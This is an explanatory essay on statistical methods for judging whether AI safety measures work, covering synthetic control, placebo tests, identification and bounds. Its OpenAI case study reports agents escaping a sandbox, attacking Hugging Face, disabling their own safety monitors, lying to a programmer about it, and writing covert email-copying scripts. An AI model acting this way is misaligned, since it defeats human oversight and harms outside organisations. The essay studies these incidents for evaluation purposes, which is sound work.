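Averaging is the safest of these methods when there are few states, but it has almost no statistical power. With ten states, it detected a true 2% effect in 6.5% of runs, hardly more often than it reported an effect when there was none.

Measuring the effect of a law on AI is even harder when it starts in a single country, as often happens. Once the analyst has averaged the weeks, the comparison of Norway and Sweden consists of four numbers, and the analyst can't tell from them how far two countries' changes normally differ. Having millions of conversations doesn't help, because a scandal in Norway affects all the Norwegian ones. Suppose a country's average rate typically shifts by 8 per million from one twelve-week period to the next for reasons specific to that country. The difference between two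 such shifts has a standard error of √(8² + 8²), or 11.3, so the estimated effect of −12 is only about one standard error from zero. The analyst can learn the size of a typical shift only by looking at more countries.

### Building a comparison from several countries

With more countries, there is also a choice of which ones to compare against. The table gives harmful conversations per million in four invented countries. Country A gets the filter after the third period, and B, C and D never get it.

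| Country | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 52 | 61 | 45 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 50 | 50 |

With B as the comparison, difference-in-differences gives an effect of −31. With C it gives −11, and with D it gives +3, which would mean the filter made things slightly worse. An analyst who picked the comparison after seeing these results could choose whether to report a benefit or a harm.

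The synthetic control method takes this choice out of the analyst's hands, or most of it. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced it in 2003, and Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, sets out how to apply it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Assemble a donor pool of comparable units that did not get the measure.
2. Choose the characteristics to match, normally earlier values of the outcome and other things that predict it, such as the share of teenage users.
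3. Find the weights that bring the donors' weighted average as close as possible to the treated unit on those characteristics. No weight may be negative, and the weights must sum to 1.
4. Check how well the weighted average tracked the treated unit before the measure, and stop if it did so badly.
5. Subtract the weighted average from the treated unit's outcome after the measure. The gap is the estimated effect.
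6. Repeat the procedure for each donor as if it had got the measure, to see how large a gap arises without one.

"As close as possible" in the third step means minimising

Σ vₕ × (treated unit's value of h − donors' weighted average of h)²

where h runs over the characteristics and vₕ is the importance of each. One way to set the importances is to try several on the first half of the earlier record and keep those that best predict the second half.

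In the example, weights of 0.5 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.2 for D reproduce A's earlier rates exactly. For the first period, 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 is 54, and the other two periods come to 52 and 61. The same weights applied to the later rates give

0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 63

This is the counterfactual. The observed rate is 45, so the estimated effect is −18, a fall of 29%.

The limits on the weights keep the counterfactual within the range of the donors' outcomes. If A's rate had been 95 in the first period, no permitted weights could have matched it, and the analyst would have recognized the problem from the poor fit. An ordinary regression would instead fit A by giving some countries negative weights, and so extrapolate beyond the data.

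Abadie illustrates the method with a study of how German reunification in 1990 affected income per person in West Germany. Synthetic West Germany was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands, and the other eleven candidate countries got no weight. From 1960 until reunification, its income per person closely tracked that of the real West Germany, but a simple average of all sixteen countries did not. A regression on the same data gave negative weights to Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain.

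A short list of donors also lets people who know those countries judge the result. Reunification may have drawn trade and investment away from Austria and the other small neighbours. If so, the comparison was too low, and West Germany's true loss was larger than the estimate.

### Placebo runs across countries

The sixth step is a placebo test, which takes the place of a standard error. It treats each donor country in turn as if it had received the filter and builds a synthetic version of it from the other donors. The results below leave country A out of the placebo runs because the filter changed A's rate, although Abadie's basic version keeps the treated unit in.

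| Country treated as having the filter | Typical gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| A (real) | 0 | −18 |
| B | 13 | +10 |
| C | 9 | −2 |
| D | 17 | −10 |

A has the largest gap after the filter, but B and D have gaps of 10 without any filter at all. They also fitted badly beforehand, and a country that fits badly before will tend to have a large gap afterwards too. The standard test therefore divides the typical gap after by the typical gap before. This gives 0.8 for B, 0.3 for C, 0.6 for D and infinity for A, whose earlier fit was perfect. The p-value is the share of all the countries, A included, with a ratio at least as large as A's:

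p = (number of countries with a ratio at least as large as A's) / (number of donors + 1)

A comes first out of four, so p is 1/4. With three donors, p can't be lower, even if the filter eliminated harm entirely. For p to reach 0.05, A would have to come first out of 20, which takes 19 donors. If one of those 19 had a larger ratio than A, p would be 0.10.

This would be an exact test if the treated country had been chosen at random, but countries don't adopt laws that way. Abadie accepts this and treats the p-value as a measure of how unusual the treated unit is compared with the others. He adds that it can be hard even to define a placebo. In the German study, each placebo run treats another country as the one that reunified, and he notes that France had no obvious country to reunify with.

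### When the method can't recover the effect

Effect size is the condition that matters most for safety measures. A synthetic control usually estimates the effect on one unit, so shocks that hit only that unit don't average out. According to Abadie, small effects will be "indistinguishable from other shocks", especially if the outcome is volatile, and even a large effect can be hard to detect in a very volatile series.

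For the chat service, suppose the placebo gaps for 19 donor countries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of the rate. The filter would need to change the rate by about 30% to have an 80% chance of producing a larger gap than all 19 placebos. A filter that removes a tenth of harmful conversations would usually produce a gap within the placebos' range. Adding donors lowers the smallest possible p-value but doesn't reduce the fluctuations specific to the treated country. Only those fluctuations obscure the filter's effect, because a good synthetic control reproduces the ones that all countries share. Abadie suggests smoothing out noise in every series before applying the method.

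His other conditions apply to almost any comparison between groups:

- The donors must not adopt a similar measure or suffer a large shock of their own during the study. For a study of California's 1988 tobacco programme, Abadie and his co-authors dropped states that had started large programmes or sharply raised tobacco taxes.
- The donors must resemble the treated unit individually. An average of one very safe country and one very dangerous one may match A's rate without behaving like A when something changes.
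- Nobody must react before the recorded start date. A company might switch on its filter a month before the law requires it. The analyst can then set the start date earlier, which does no harm, because the method estimates a separate effect for each period.
- The measure must not affect the donors. Dropping neighbouring countries guards against this kind of interference, but neighbours are often the best match because the same events affect them.

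### Matching noise

A close fit before the measure is reassuring only if the weights reproduce something lasting. Abadie explains this with a model of the outcome without the measure. In a simplified form, for country j in week t, it is

Y(0) = δₜ + λₜ × μⱼ + noise

The first term, δₜ, is a trend common to all countries. The second, λₜ, is an event that affects countries differently, and μⱼ is how strongly country j responds to it. For example, a trick for evading the model's rules that works only in English matters more where more people write in English. If λₜ never changes, trends are parallel and difference-in-differences works. If it does change, the synthetic control has to respond as strongly as the treated country does. Nobody observes μⱼ, so the method matches past outcomes and assumes that they reflect it.

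With few earlier periods and a lot of noise, the weights can match the noise rather than the underlying rates. Suppose A's underlying rates in the example were 66, 55 and 58, but the recorded rates were 54, 52 and 61 because of noise. The weights that match the underlying rates are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. They give a counterfactual of 57 instead of 63, and an effect of −12 instead of −18. The weights fitted to the recorded rates therefore overstate the effect by half, even though they fit those rates perfectly.

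The risk of overfitting rises with the noise and with the number of donors, because a larger pool offers more ways to match by accident. It falls with the number of periods recorded before the filter, provided the fit stays good. An operator can test for overfitting by choosing the weights from the first part of that record and comparing the synthetic country with the real one over the rest. If the gap there is large, the weights matched noise.

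The analyst still chooses the donors, the characteristics and the length of the record. Dropping one donor at a time from the example gives reductions of 24%, 29% and 30%, so the result doesn't depend on any single country. In other data it might, and an analyst who tries many versions can report the most flattering one. Abadie points out that synthetic control, unlike most methods, allows a safeguard against this. The weights depend only on data from before the measure, so a regulator could calculate and publish them before a law takes effect, when nobody knows which choice will make the law look better.

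Synthetic difference-in-differences, which Dmitry Arkhangelsky, Susan Athey and colleagues published in 2021, combines the two methods. The weighted average no longer has to match the treated unit's level, only to move in parallel with it. If all of A's rates in the example were 40 higher, no weighted average of the donors could reach them, and a synthetic control would fail. The combined method could keep the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, treat the difference of 40 as permanent and still find an effect of −18. It also gives more weight to those earlier periods that best predict the donors' later outcomes, so a stretch of unusual weeks a year ago has little effect on the estimate. But the analyst again has to assume that the gap between the treated unit and its comparison would have stayed the same without the measure.

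### An AI writing tool for petitions

Change.org, a website where people write and sign petitions, introduced a tool in 2023 that uses an OpenAI model to draft a petition from a short description. It gave the United States, Britain and Canada full access at the start of October but made Australia wait until December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used Australia as the comparison group for the eleven weeks in between. The tool isn't a safety measure, but evaluating one this way would require a similar staggered release.

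The baseline was 65 weeks long. Corpus and colleagues left out the following 26 weeks, when the company was testing the tool on an unknown share of users. They measured the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not a writer used it, because they couldn't reliably tell who had used it. They estimate that more than half of the petitions written with access were AI-generated.

| Outcome | Usual level | Estimated effect of access | 95% interval |
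|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 110 | +53.6 | +47.1 to +60.2 |
| Median reading level (American school grade) | 8 | +1.5 | +1.1 to +1.8 |
| Average similarity between petitions (scale of −1 to 1) | 0.24 | +0.056 | +0.049 to +0.063 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | about 35% | −2.5 points | −6.4 to +1.3 points |

Petitions became longer, more complex and more alike. Independent raters also judged those written with access to be better written and more persuasive. But the share of petitions with a comment did not rise, nor did the share with at least ten signatures. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may lack local knowledge, that readers may suspect AI use, or that writers may feel less attached to the text and share it less. It isn't possible to tell from the study which of these explanations is correct.

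The effects on the text are convincing because they are large and appeared together with the tool. The finding on outcomes is less secure than its interval suggests. The calculation allows petitions from the same month to share a shock but treats different months as independent. When conditions persist, this can make the interval much too narrow, as the imaginary state laws showed. Corpus and colleagues also allowed for correlation within each country and report that their results held, but that correction was unreliable with six states, and this study has only four countries. A wider interval would make a modest improvement harder to rule out.

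Australia's national referendum on 14 October 2023 may also have made the second week of the comparison unusual. If the campaign led Australians to comment on more petitions than usual, the tool would look less useful than it was. Corpus and colleagues ran a second analysis that offers some protection against this, using synthetic controls that also drew on New Zealand and India. Both countries also got the tool late, but their earlier trends differed too much for a direct comparison. The results were consistent with the main ones. However, with only three untreated countries, placebo runs for any one treated country could not give a p-value below 1/4.

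Corpus and colleagues needed another method for the number of people writing petitions, because the trends before the tool was introduced were not parallel. They used a Bayesian structural time series, a model that learns trends and seasonal patterns from the earlier data and forecasts what would have happened without the tool. Participation was 354 users below the forecast, with an interval from 2,167 below to 1,263 above, so there was no sign that the tool had changed the number of writers.

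They also followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access to the tool between petitions, 40.5% of first petitions and 35.7% of second ones drew a comment within 30 days. Second petitions also did worse among people who never had access, which Corpus and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. They emphasise that the drop was statistically significant only for the people who gained access. But the two drops are similar, at 25% and 18% reductions in the odds of a comment, and they differ by less than one standard error. This part of the study therefore adds little evidence that the tool made outcomes worse.

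### Uneven gains within one model version

When a company releases a new model everywhere on the same day, no untreated country is left to serve as a comparison group, but some users may gain more from the release than others. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), from Google, presents an estimator based on this difference. For example, a new version might be much better at coding and only slightly better at writing. People who mostly code would then experience a larger improvement than people who mostly write, while both groups see the same advertising and news.

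In a hypothetical example, a model's quality improves by 10 points on coding and 2 on writing. Someone who spends 80% of their time with it on coding and the rest on writing sees an average improvement of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2, or 8.4 points. Someone who spends 20% on coding sees 3.6. If the first person's use rises by 12% and the second's by 7.2%, the first person had 4.8 points more improvement in quality and 4.8 percentage points more growth in use, or 1 percentage point of growth per point of quality. At that rate, quality explains 8.4 percentage points of the first person's 12% increase, and the remaining 3.6 came from something that affected both people.

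The paper tests the estimator on synthetic data, where the true effect is known. The raw estimate recovered 81–88% of the effect. The shortfall came from errors in measuring what each person uses the model for, which made coders and writers look more alike than they are. Two measurements of the same usage pattern had an average correlation of 0.861, and correcting for the measurement error brought the estimate to 1.017 times the true effect, with an interval from 0.915 to 1.109. Each person's mix of tasks has to be measured before the release, because a better coding model draws people towards coding. Using the current mix instead recovered only 62% of the effect.

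These tests use data built to satisfy the estimator's assumptions, so they show that the arithmetic works when those assumptions hold, but not that they hold for a real release. If the company advertises its new model mainly to programmers, the advertising will also increase programmers' use of it, and the estimated effect of the model's quality will include that increase.

An operator could apply the same idea to a filter that works better in some languages than in others. If harmful conversations fall most in the languages where tests show the greatest improvement, the filter is a likely cause. This comparison can't show the effect of a filter that works equally well in every language, however much harm it prevents. Dividing the chat service's 100 harmful conversations a week among many languages would also leave few in each.

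### Why AI systems often have no comparison group

Staggered releases such as Change.org's let an evaluator compare countries that have the measure with countries that don't, until the last country gets it. Many AI companies release a model or filter worldwide at once, which leaves no such comparison. An outside analyst might then use other companies as donors, but few run services of similar size with similar users. With five donors, the smallest possible p-value in a placebo test is 1/6. Donors are also likely to change their own models during the study or add similar filters after the same scandal, and they would have to publish harm counts based on comparable definitions.

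Users who switch to the comparison service cause a different error. Suppose two equally large services each have 60 harmful conversations a week, and one adds a filter that drives ten of those conversations to the other. The counts become 50 and 70. Difference-in-differences gives a fall of 20, although the total is still 120. It counts each displaced conversation twice, as a reduction at the filtered service and as an increase in the number expected without the filter.

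National rules look more promising, because a border separates the people they cover from those they don't. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. Other European countries kept access and could serve as donors. But Italians could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else, so a company's records might count them as users in a donor country. A study of the block could also show only what happens when people lose ChatGPT, not whether the changes OpenAI made to satisfy the regulator protected anyone.

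American state laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages raise similar problems, though more data is available. Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023 and other states followed, so an analyst can build a synthetic control for each of them from the states without a law. Each new law leaves fewer states for comparison. A visitor who uses a VPN may appear to be in a state without a law, and one who moves to a site that ignores the law disappears from the figures of the sites that obey it. A fall in visits to the sites that obey the law would therefore not show that fewer minors see pornography.

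Ordinary regression can also give wrong estimates when states adopt laws at different times, because it uses states that already have a law as part of the comparison for states that adopt one later. Suppose a law lowers harm by 10 in its first year and by 20 in its second. One state adopts it in year 1 and another in year 2. Between those two years, harm falls by 10 in the late adopter as its law starts, and by 10 in the early adopter as its law's effect grows. Comparing the two gives an estimated effect of zero, although both laws work. Comparing each state only with states that have no law yet avoids this problem, but that becomes impossible once every state has one.

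## When an effect cannot be separated from the background

Once every state has adopted a law, or a company has launched its filter worldwide, an analyst can have millions of records and still be unable to tell what the measure did, because no unaffected group is left for comparison. In other cases the comparison is sound, but too few events have occurred to show an effect. Waiting for more data helps only in the second case.

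If unlimited data of the same kind (the same counts, from the same places, collected in the same way) would separate the effect from the background, the problem is precision. Otherwise, it is identification.

To tell whether more data would help, an analyst can look for two explanations, one in which the measure worked and one in which it didn't, that predict the same figures apart from random variation. Suppose the chat service averages 100 harmful conversations a week before the filter and 80 after it, and a rival service that tolerates abuse opened in the week the filter launched. The filter may have removed 20 conversations a week, or the rival may have drawn them away. Ten years of weekly counts would show averages of 100 and 80 in either case. If the analyst can't think of a plausible second explanation, the remaining doubt is about chance, and more data will reduce it.

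Whether more data would help can depend on the kind of data. The effect of tricks that reach everybody at once would average out over more weeks, but not over more users. Neither would separate the filter's effect from that of the rival's opening, because the filter had only one launch week.

### Six situations

When events are rare, a comparison is usually sound at first but too imprecise to show an effect. If an outcome occurs twice a week, an operator needs 3.4 years of data per group to detect a 20% fall. In that time, the operator will probably replace the model and attract different users, and a before-and-after comparison can then confuse the effects of those changes with the effect of the safety measure. A randomised trial avoids this problem.

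Companies often introduce several measures at once. Suppose the chat service launches its filter and a retrained model on the same Monday, and harmful conversations fall from 100 a week to 60. The records cover weeks with neither measure and weeks with both, but no weeks with the filter alone or the retrained model alone. More weeks of data would improve the estimate of the joint effect but wouldn't show how to divide it between the two measures. There may not even be a single correct way to divide it. If each measure alone would have removed 30 conversations, many of them the same ones, the two effects add up to 60 although only 40 conversations disappeared. The operator could fill in the missing combinations by launching the measures in different weeks or replaying stored messages through each one.

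A safety measure can also change how much of the harm is reported. Suppose a law requires AI companies to test their models and report incidents. Before the law, there are 100 incidents a year and companies report 20% of them. Afterwards, there are 75 and companies report 80%. Reports triple from 20 to 60, even though incidents fall by a quarter. But there would also be 60 reports if incidents had risen to 300 and companies still reported 20%. Collecting more reports cannot distinguish these two cases, but an independent estimate of the share of incidents reported could.

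If everybody gets the measure on the same day, there is no untreated group, so the analyst has to compare outcomes with their earlier level or trend. This may be reasonable when the effect is large and immediate and a search for other causes finds none. But the conclusion depends on that search, and collecting data for longer after the launch can't replace it.

When a bad outcome triggers the measure, part of the problem is regression to the mean, which the operator can reduce with a longer record. The triggering event may also change users' behavior, and that effect can be harder to remove. Suppose the operator tightens its filter every time a newspaper exposes a new trick. The article also teaches some users the trick and frightens others off. Even after a thousand such episodes, every tightening would have followed an article, so the analyst couldn't separate their effects. The analyst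 could separate them if the operator waited a week before tightening the filter after a randomly chosen half of the articles.

The last situation is a catastrophe that has never occurred. Suppose no one used the chat service to carry out a mass-casualty attack in the three years before a new safeguard or in the year after it. By the rule of three, the earlier record is compatible with a rate of up to one attack a year, and the later record with up to three. In principle this is a problem of precision that more data would solve, but collecting enough data would mean waiting for catastrophes to happen. Showing that a safeguard halves the rate would take a record of about 47 attacks without the safeguard, which is 4,700 years if attacks happen once a century. Evidence therefore has to come from tests of the safeguard or from less serious events, and using it requires an assumption about how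 those relate to the catastrophe.

### Seventeen events in the history of driverless cars

Abraham and colleagues tested whether 17 events had changed the number of driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which draws on press reports. The events were eight regulatory actions, three fatal crashes, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. For each event, they compared the monthly average in the six months before with the average in the six months after. None of the differences was significant after they corrected the p-values for the number of tests.

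The database has 75 incidents over 128 months, so a six-month window contains about 3.5 on average. An exact test comparing two such windows can show a drop with a p-value below 0.05 only if there were at least six incidents before the event, even if none came after it. Only about 14% of windows would contain six or more. A measure that ended all incidents would therefore usually fail to give a significant result, even before any correction. Abraham and colleagues instead used t-tests on the monthly figures, but those figures come from the same few incidents.

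The direction of the changes is no more informative. Incidents fell after three of the eight events that the researchers expected to reduce them, rose after four and changed little after one. Of the nine events that they expected to increase incidents, four came before a fall and three before a rise.

Abraham and colleagues call this null result "substantively informative rather than methodologically problematic". They suggest that companies react so quickly to a crash that the following six months include both the shock and the response to it. This may be true, but the null result is hardly evidence for it, because the tests would probably have found nothing even if companies had reacted slowly.

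The effect of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 can't be separated from the effect of Uber suspending its tests within nine days. The analysis treats the crash and the suspension as separate events, but because both happened in March, they have the same time windows and the same estimate, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations. It can't be the separate effect of each. A fuller record of incidents wouldn't help, because almost the whole period after the crash is also after the suspension.

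Other companies experienced the publicity without Uber's suspension, but according to Abraham and colleagues, the rest of the industry also reduced its testing on public roads. To use these companies' collisions per mile as a comparison, an analyst would need to know how each company had changed where and when it drove.

### TikTok's deepfake policy

The same researchers tested 22 attempts to govern deepfakes, this time comparing the three months before each with the three months after. The most striking result came after TikTok's policy update of August 2020, when their measure of risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations (corrected p = 0.002). They read this as "strong mitigation" and conclude that early intervention by platforms "did work".

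The measure of risk is the residual of a statistical model, meaning the part of the data that the model doesn't explain. For each month, the model predicts a number of incidents from the availability of deepfake tools, worldwide searches for the word "deepfake" and a trend over time. The risk is then

risk = log(recorded incidents) − log(predicted incidents)

This measure of risk falls if incidents become rarer, but it also falls if the prediction rises by more than incidents do. From March 2017 to June 2020, the database recorded an average of 0.2 deepfake incidents a month, and average risk was −0.05 standard deviations. From July 2020 to February 2022, it recorded 0.3 a month, and average risk was −0.83 standard deviations. Average risk therefore fell even though the database recorded more incidents a month.

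At 0.3 incidents a month, at least 70% of months have none, and zero has no logarithm. An analyst who uses this formula has to replace the zeros with a small number, and the choice affects the result. Going from one incident to none lowers the risk by 0.7 on the log scale if the replacement is 0.5, and by 4.6 if it is 0.01.

A few incidents can also produce a very small p-value. Suppose there was one incident in each of the three months before the policy and none in the three months after. If the prediction hardly changes, the three earlier values are almost identical, and so are the three later ones. A t-test compares the gap between the groups with the variation within them, so its p-value would be tiny, but an exact test on the counts, three against zero, gives a p-value of 0.25. These counts are invented, but at the rates of the time, a three-month window would average less than one incident.

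Timing is also a problem. When Abraham and colleagues divided the whole series into five periods, a low period ran from July 2020, the month before TikTok's update, to September 2021. They labelled it "COVID-era suppression". With so few incidents, the start date could easily be wrong by a month or more, so the policy could still have caused the fall. But the pandemic could also explain it, and more incidents of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation was right.

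It is also hard to see how a rule on one platform could have so large an effect on a worldwide count, unless TikTok was the source of much of it. By the same method, risk rose almost as much after Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build better detectors, began in December 2019 (1.77 standard deviations, corrected p = 0.006) as it fell after TikTok's update. The researchers suggest that the competition led people to discover more deepfakes. When they grouped the measures into four waves, risk rose significantly around the first two, and they attributed those rises to an existing upward trend. They could have applied the same caution to the fall after TikTok's update.

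Some of the other measures were too close together for any monthly series to separate their effects. The American executive order on AI and the G7's code of conduct both date from 30 October 2023, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments agreed to cooperate on AI safety, followed two days later. The three-month window for the EU's AI Act begins in August 2024, when the law entered into force, but the Act's prohibitions applied only from February 2025. The lack of a fall in that window is therefore not evidence that the prohibitions failed.

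Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the measures weren't randomly assigned, that the windows may overlap with other events or longer trends, and that their results are descriptive. They also warn that the database probably misses many early deepfakes because newspapers paid less attention to them. Given these limits, their conclusion that platform intervention worked is too strong, but the data don't show that TikTok's policy failed either. Daily samples of videos from TikTok and from a platform that kept its old rules would have been much better evidence.

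### OpenAI's measures after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery of suspicious internal activity to 19 July.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response:

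- Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored this work case by case.
- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.
- It began to require stronger isolation between research systems, and between those systems and the internet.
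- It extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to its most capable models.
- It applied its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, at more stages.

Further incidents followed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, places another escape on the weekend of 19–20 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced a second pause hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on government websites during the summer. Training resumed on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access, according to Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. (Singh dates the September escape to the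 2nd, which doesn't fit Kahn's account.)

Two more incidents came within a week of the restart. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes an agent that switched off safety alerts on 3 October and another that removed its own monitor on 6 October and then told a programmer it had not.

A model that isn't running can't take unauthorised actions, so even without statistics we know that each pause prevented any that the paused work would have caused during that time. This doesn't show that the work was safer when it resumed, just as Cruise's suspension didn't show that its cars had become safer per mile. The first pause was also only partial, because OpenAI kept smaller training runs and evaluations going.

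Incident counts cannot be used to separate the effects of monitoring, isolation and alignment training. OpenAI introduced all three within about a month of one another in response to the same attack, and the published record includes no comparable group of agents without them. Recording more incidents under the same conditions would not solve this problem, however many were recorded.

Even their joint effect is unclear, because the measures changed what OpenAI could detect, and the record from before them is probably incomplete. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover all training and other use of models with tools. Staff could also misjudge alerts. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

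OpenAI has since searched its past activity for other incidents, and Singh reports that the company has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would rise steeply after August, even if most of the incidents had happened earlier. The count also depends on what is treated as a single incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the agents hacked four services besides Hugging Face in July, so the attack could count as one incident or five.

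A total count of incidents has the same weakness. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents showing a loss of control. To tell whether such incidents became rarer, an analyst would need the date of each one and how much work agents were doing at the time.

According to the summary of Kahn's article, the upgrades made after July "proved insufficient". That is correct if it means they didn't prevent every escape, as the one in September shows, but they may still have had an effect. Without them there might have been ten escapes by late September, or still only one. The September escape was brief and gave the model only limited internet access, while the July attack lasted more than two days. We would expect this difference if containment had improved, but two incidents in different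 circumstances can't establish that it did.

The October incidents occurred during internal coding jobs, so they provide little evidence about whether the ban on internet access made training safer. They matter more for the reliability of future counts, because if agents sometimes disable their monitors, a fall in alerts could mean that violations became rarer or that fewer monitors were working. The Korea Times also reports that OpenAI found several other cases in which agents had launched software with monitoring switched off.

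A safety measure may also have contributed to an incident. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI thinks the behaviour might stem from training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads, but that the company is uncertain. If this explanation is right, judging the training only by a count of successful prompt injections would overstate its benefit, because the count would leave out this side effect.

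Testing the safeguards directly could answer some of these questions. OpenAI could run recorded agent sessions, including known violations, through its old and new monitors and compare how many violations each one catches. Outsiders can test the isolation. Singh reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October, so the boundaries still had gaps, whether or not any agent had used them. METR will also assess monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro. Such tests can measure how well individual safeguards work, but not how often agents would try to get past them in ordinary use.

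### Bounds instead of a single number

When the data can't determine an effect, they may still rule out some values. Partial identification, which the economist Charles Manski developed from around 1990, gives the range of effects compatible with the data and a stated set of assumptions. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range, and readers can decide which assumptions they accept.

Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a month, and its monitors never miss an unauthorised action in a task they cover. The company monitors the 4,000 tasks it considers riskiest and finds unauthorised actions in 200 of them, or 5%. It then introduces new safeguards and extends monitoring to 9,000 tasks, where it finds unauthorised actions in 270, or 3%. The number of tasks with recorded unauthorised actions has risen by 35%.

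Nobody knows what happened in the 6,000 unmonitored tasks before the change or in the 1,000 after it. At one extreme, none of them involved an unauthorised action, and at the other, all of them did. The true number before the change was therefore between 200 and 6,200, and the true number after it was between 270 and 1,270. The lowest possible change is 270 − 6,200, and the highest is 1,270 − 200. The table shows how assumptions about the unmonitored tasks narrow the range:

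| Assumed risk of unmonitored tasks | Tasks with unauthorised actions before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 200 to 6,200 | 270 to 1,270 | −5,930 to +1,070 |
| No higher than for monitored tasks in the same month | 200 to 500 | 270 to 300 | −230 to +100 |
| At least half as high, but no higher | 350 to 500 | 285 to 300 | −215 to −50 |
| Exactly as high | 500 | 300 | −200 |

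With no assumption, the range is too wide to be useful. The assumption in the second row is plausible for a company that monitors its riskiest work first, as OpenAI says it tried to do, but it would be wrong if the company had misjudged which work was risky. Even with that assumption, the company can't tell whether unauthorised actions became more or less common. The assumption in the third row is enough to show that they became less common. The last row gives a single number only because its assumption fills in everything the company doesn't know.

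The company can also work out how strong an assumption it needs to conclude that the total fell. If unmonitored tasks had a fraction r of the risk of monitored ones before the change, the earlier total was 200 + 300 × r. The later total was at most 300, provided that unmonitored tasks were no riskier than monitored ones, so the total must have fallen if r was greater than one third. People who disagree about whether the safeguards helped can then debate the value of r.

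These ranges describe the change in unauthorised actions, which equals the effect of the safeguards only if nothing else changed. If a new model or different tasks could have raised or lowered the monthly number by up to 50, the range in the third row widens from between −215 and −50 to between −265 and 0, so the fall may not be due to the safeguards.

Chance adds uncertainty. If the 200 recorded cases were independent, their number would vary by about 14 from month to month. A full analysis would therefore include a confidence interval around each end of the range. Ten times as many tasks would make those intervals narrower in percentage terms, but the range itself would stay the same.

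Bounds can also be put on the effect of one measure when several are introduced together. When the chat service launched its filter and retrained model on the same day, harmful conversations fell from 100 to 60. If neither measure ever adds harm, alone or in combination with the other, the filter alone would have left between 60 and 100, a reduction of 0 to 40. If a replay shows that the filter would have blocked 25 of the 100, and users don't try again after being blocked, the range narrows to a single estimate of 25.

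The company with the agents could narrow its range by reading logs from before the change, if it kept them. Suppose its staff examine a random 1,000 of the 6,000 unmonitored tasks and find unauthorised actions in 40, or 4%. The estimated total before the change would be 200 + 240, or 440. The later total is still between 285 and 300, so the estimated change is between −155 and −140. Sampling adds a standard error of about 37 tasks, which the company could reduce by reading more logs.

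## Reporting an uncertain result and deciding what to do

An operator that can estimate only a range for a measure's effect must still report the result and decide whether to keep the measure. Suppose the chat service planned to compare the 16 weeks before its filter's launch with the 16 weeks after. It had replaced the underlying model four weeks before the launch, so older records are a poor guide, and its managers want a decision after only four weeks of filtering. Confirmed harmful responses have averaged 85 a week, down from 100. The estimated effect is a fall of 15 a week, with a 95% interval from a fall of 43 to a rise of 13 and a p-value of 0.29.

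### What a report has to contain

Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, give the current checklist for reporting randomised medical trials. The companion paper, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, quotes the principle behind it: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". By the same principle, a report on the filter should give at least the following:

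| Item | What the chat service would write |
|---|---|
| Estimate and interval | 15 fewer harmful responses a week, 95% interval from 43 fewer to 13 more |
| Minimum detectable effect | A fall of 40 a week, with 80% power |
| Outcome and analysis fixed in advance | The definition and plan, dated before the launch, and the later cut from 16 weeks to four |
| Everything else that changed | A new model four weeks before the launch, but the same reviewers and policy |
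| Checks that could have failed | Harm that the filter does not target, which fell by 1% |
| Analyses tried | Three, with estimates of −9, −15 and −18 |

A plan fixed in advance is convincing only if outsiders can verify its date. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI evaluations that includes whether developers publicly registered their plan, including how they would select tasks, before they built the evaluation. Wilder and Zhou point out that machine-learning conferences don't require registration, although many journals do for field experiments.

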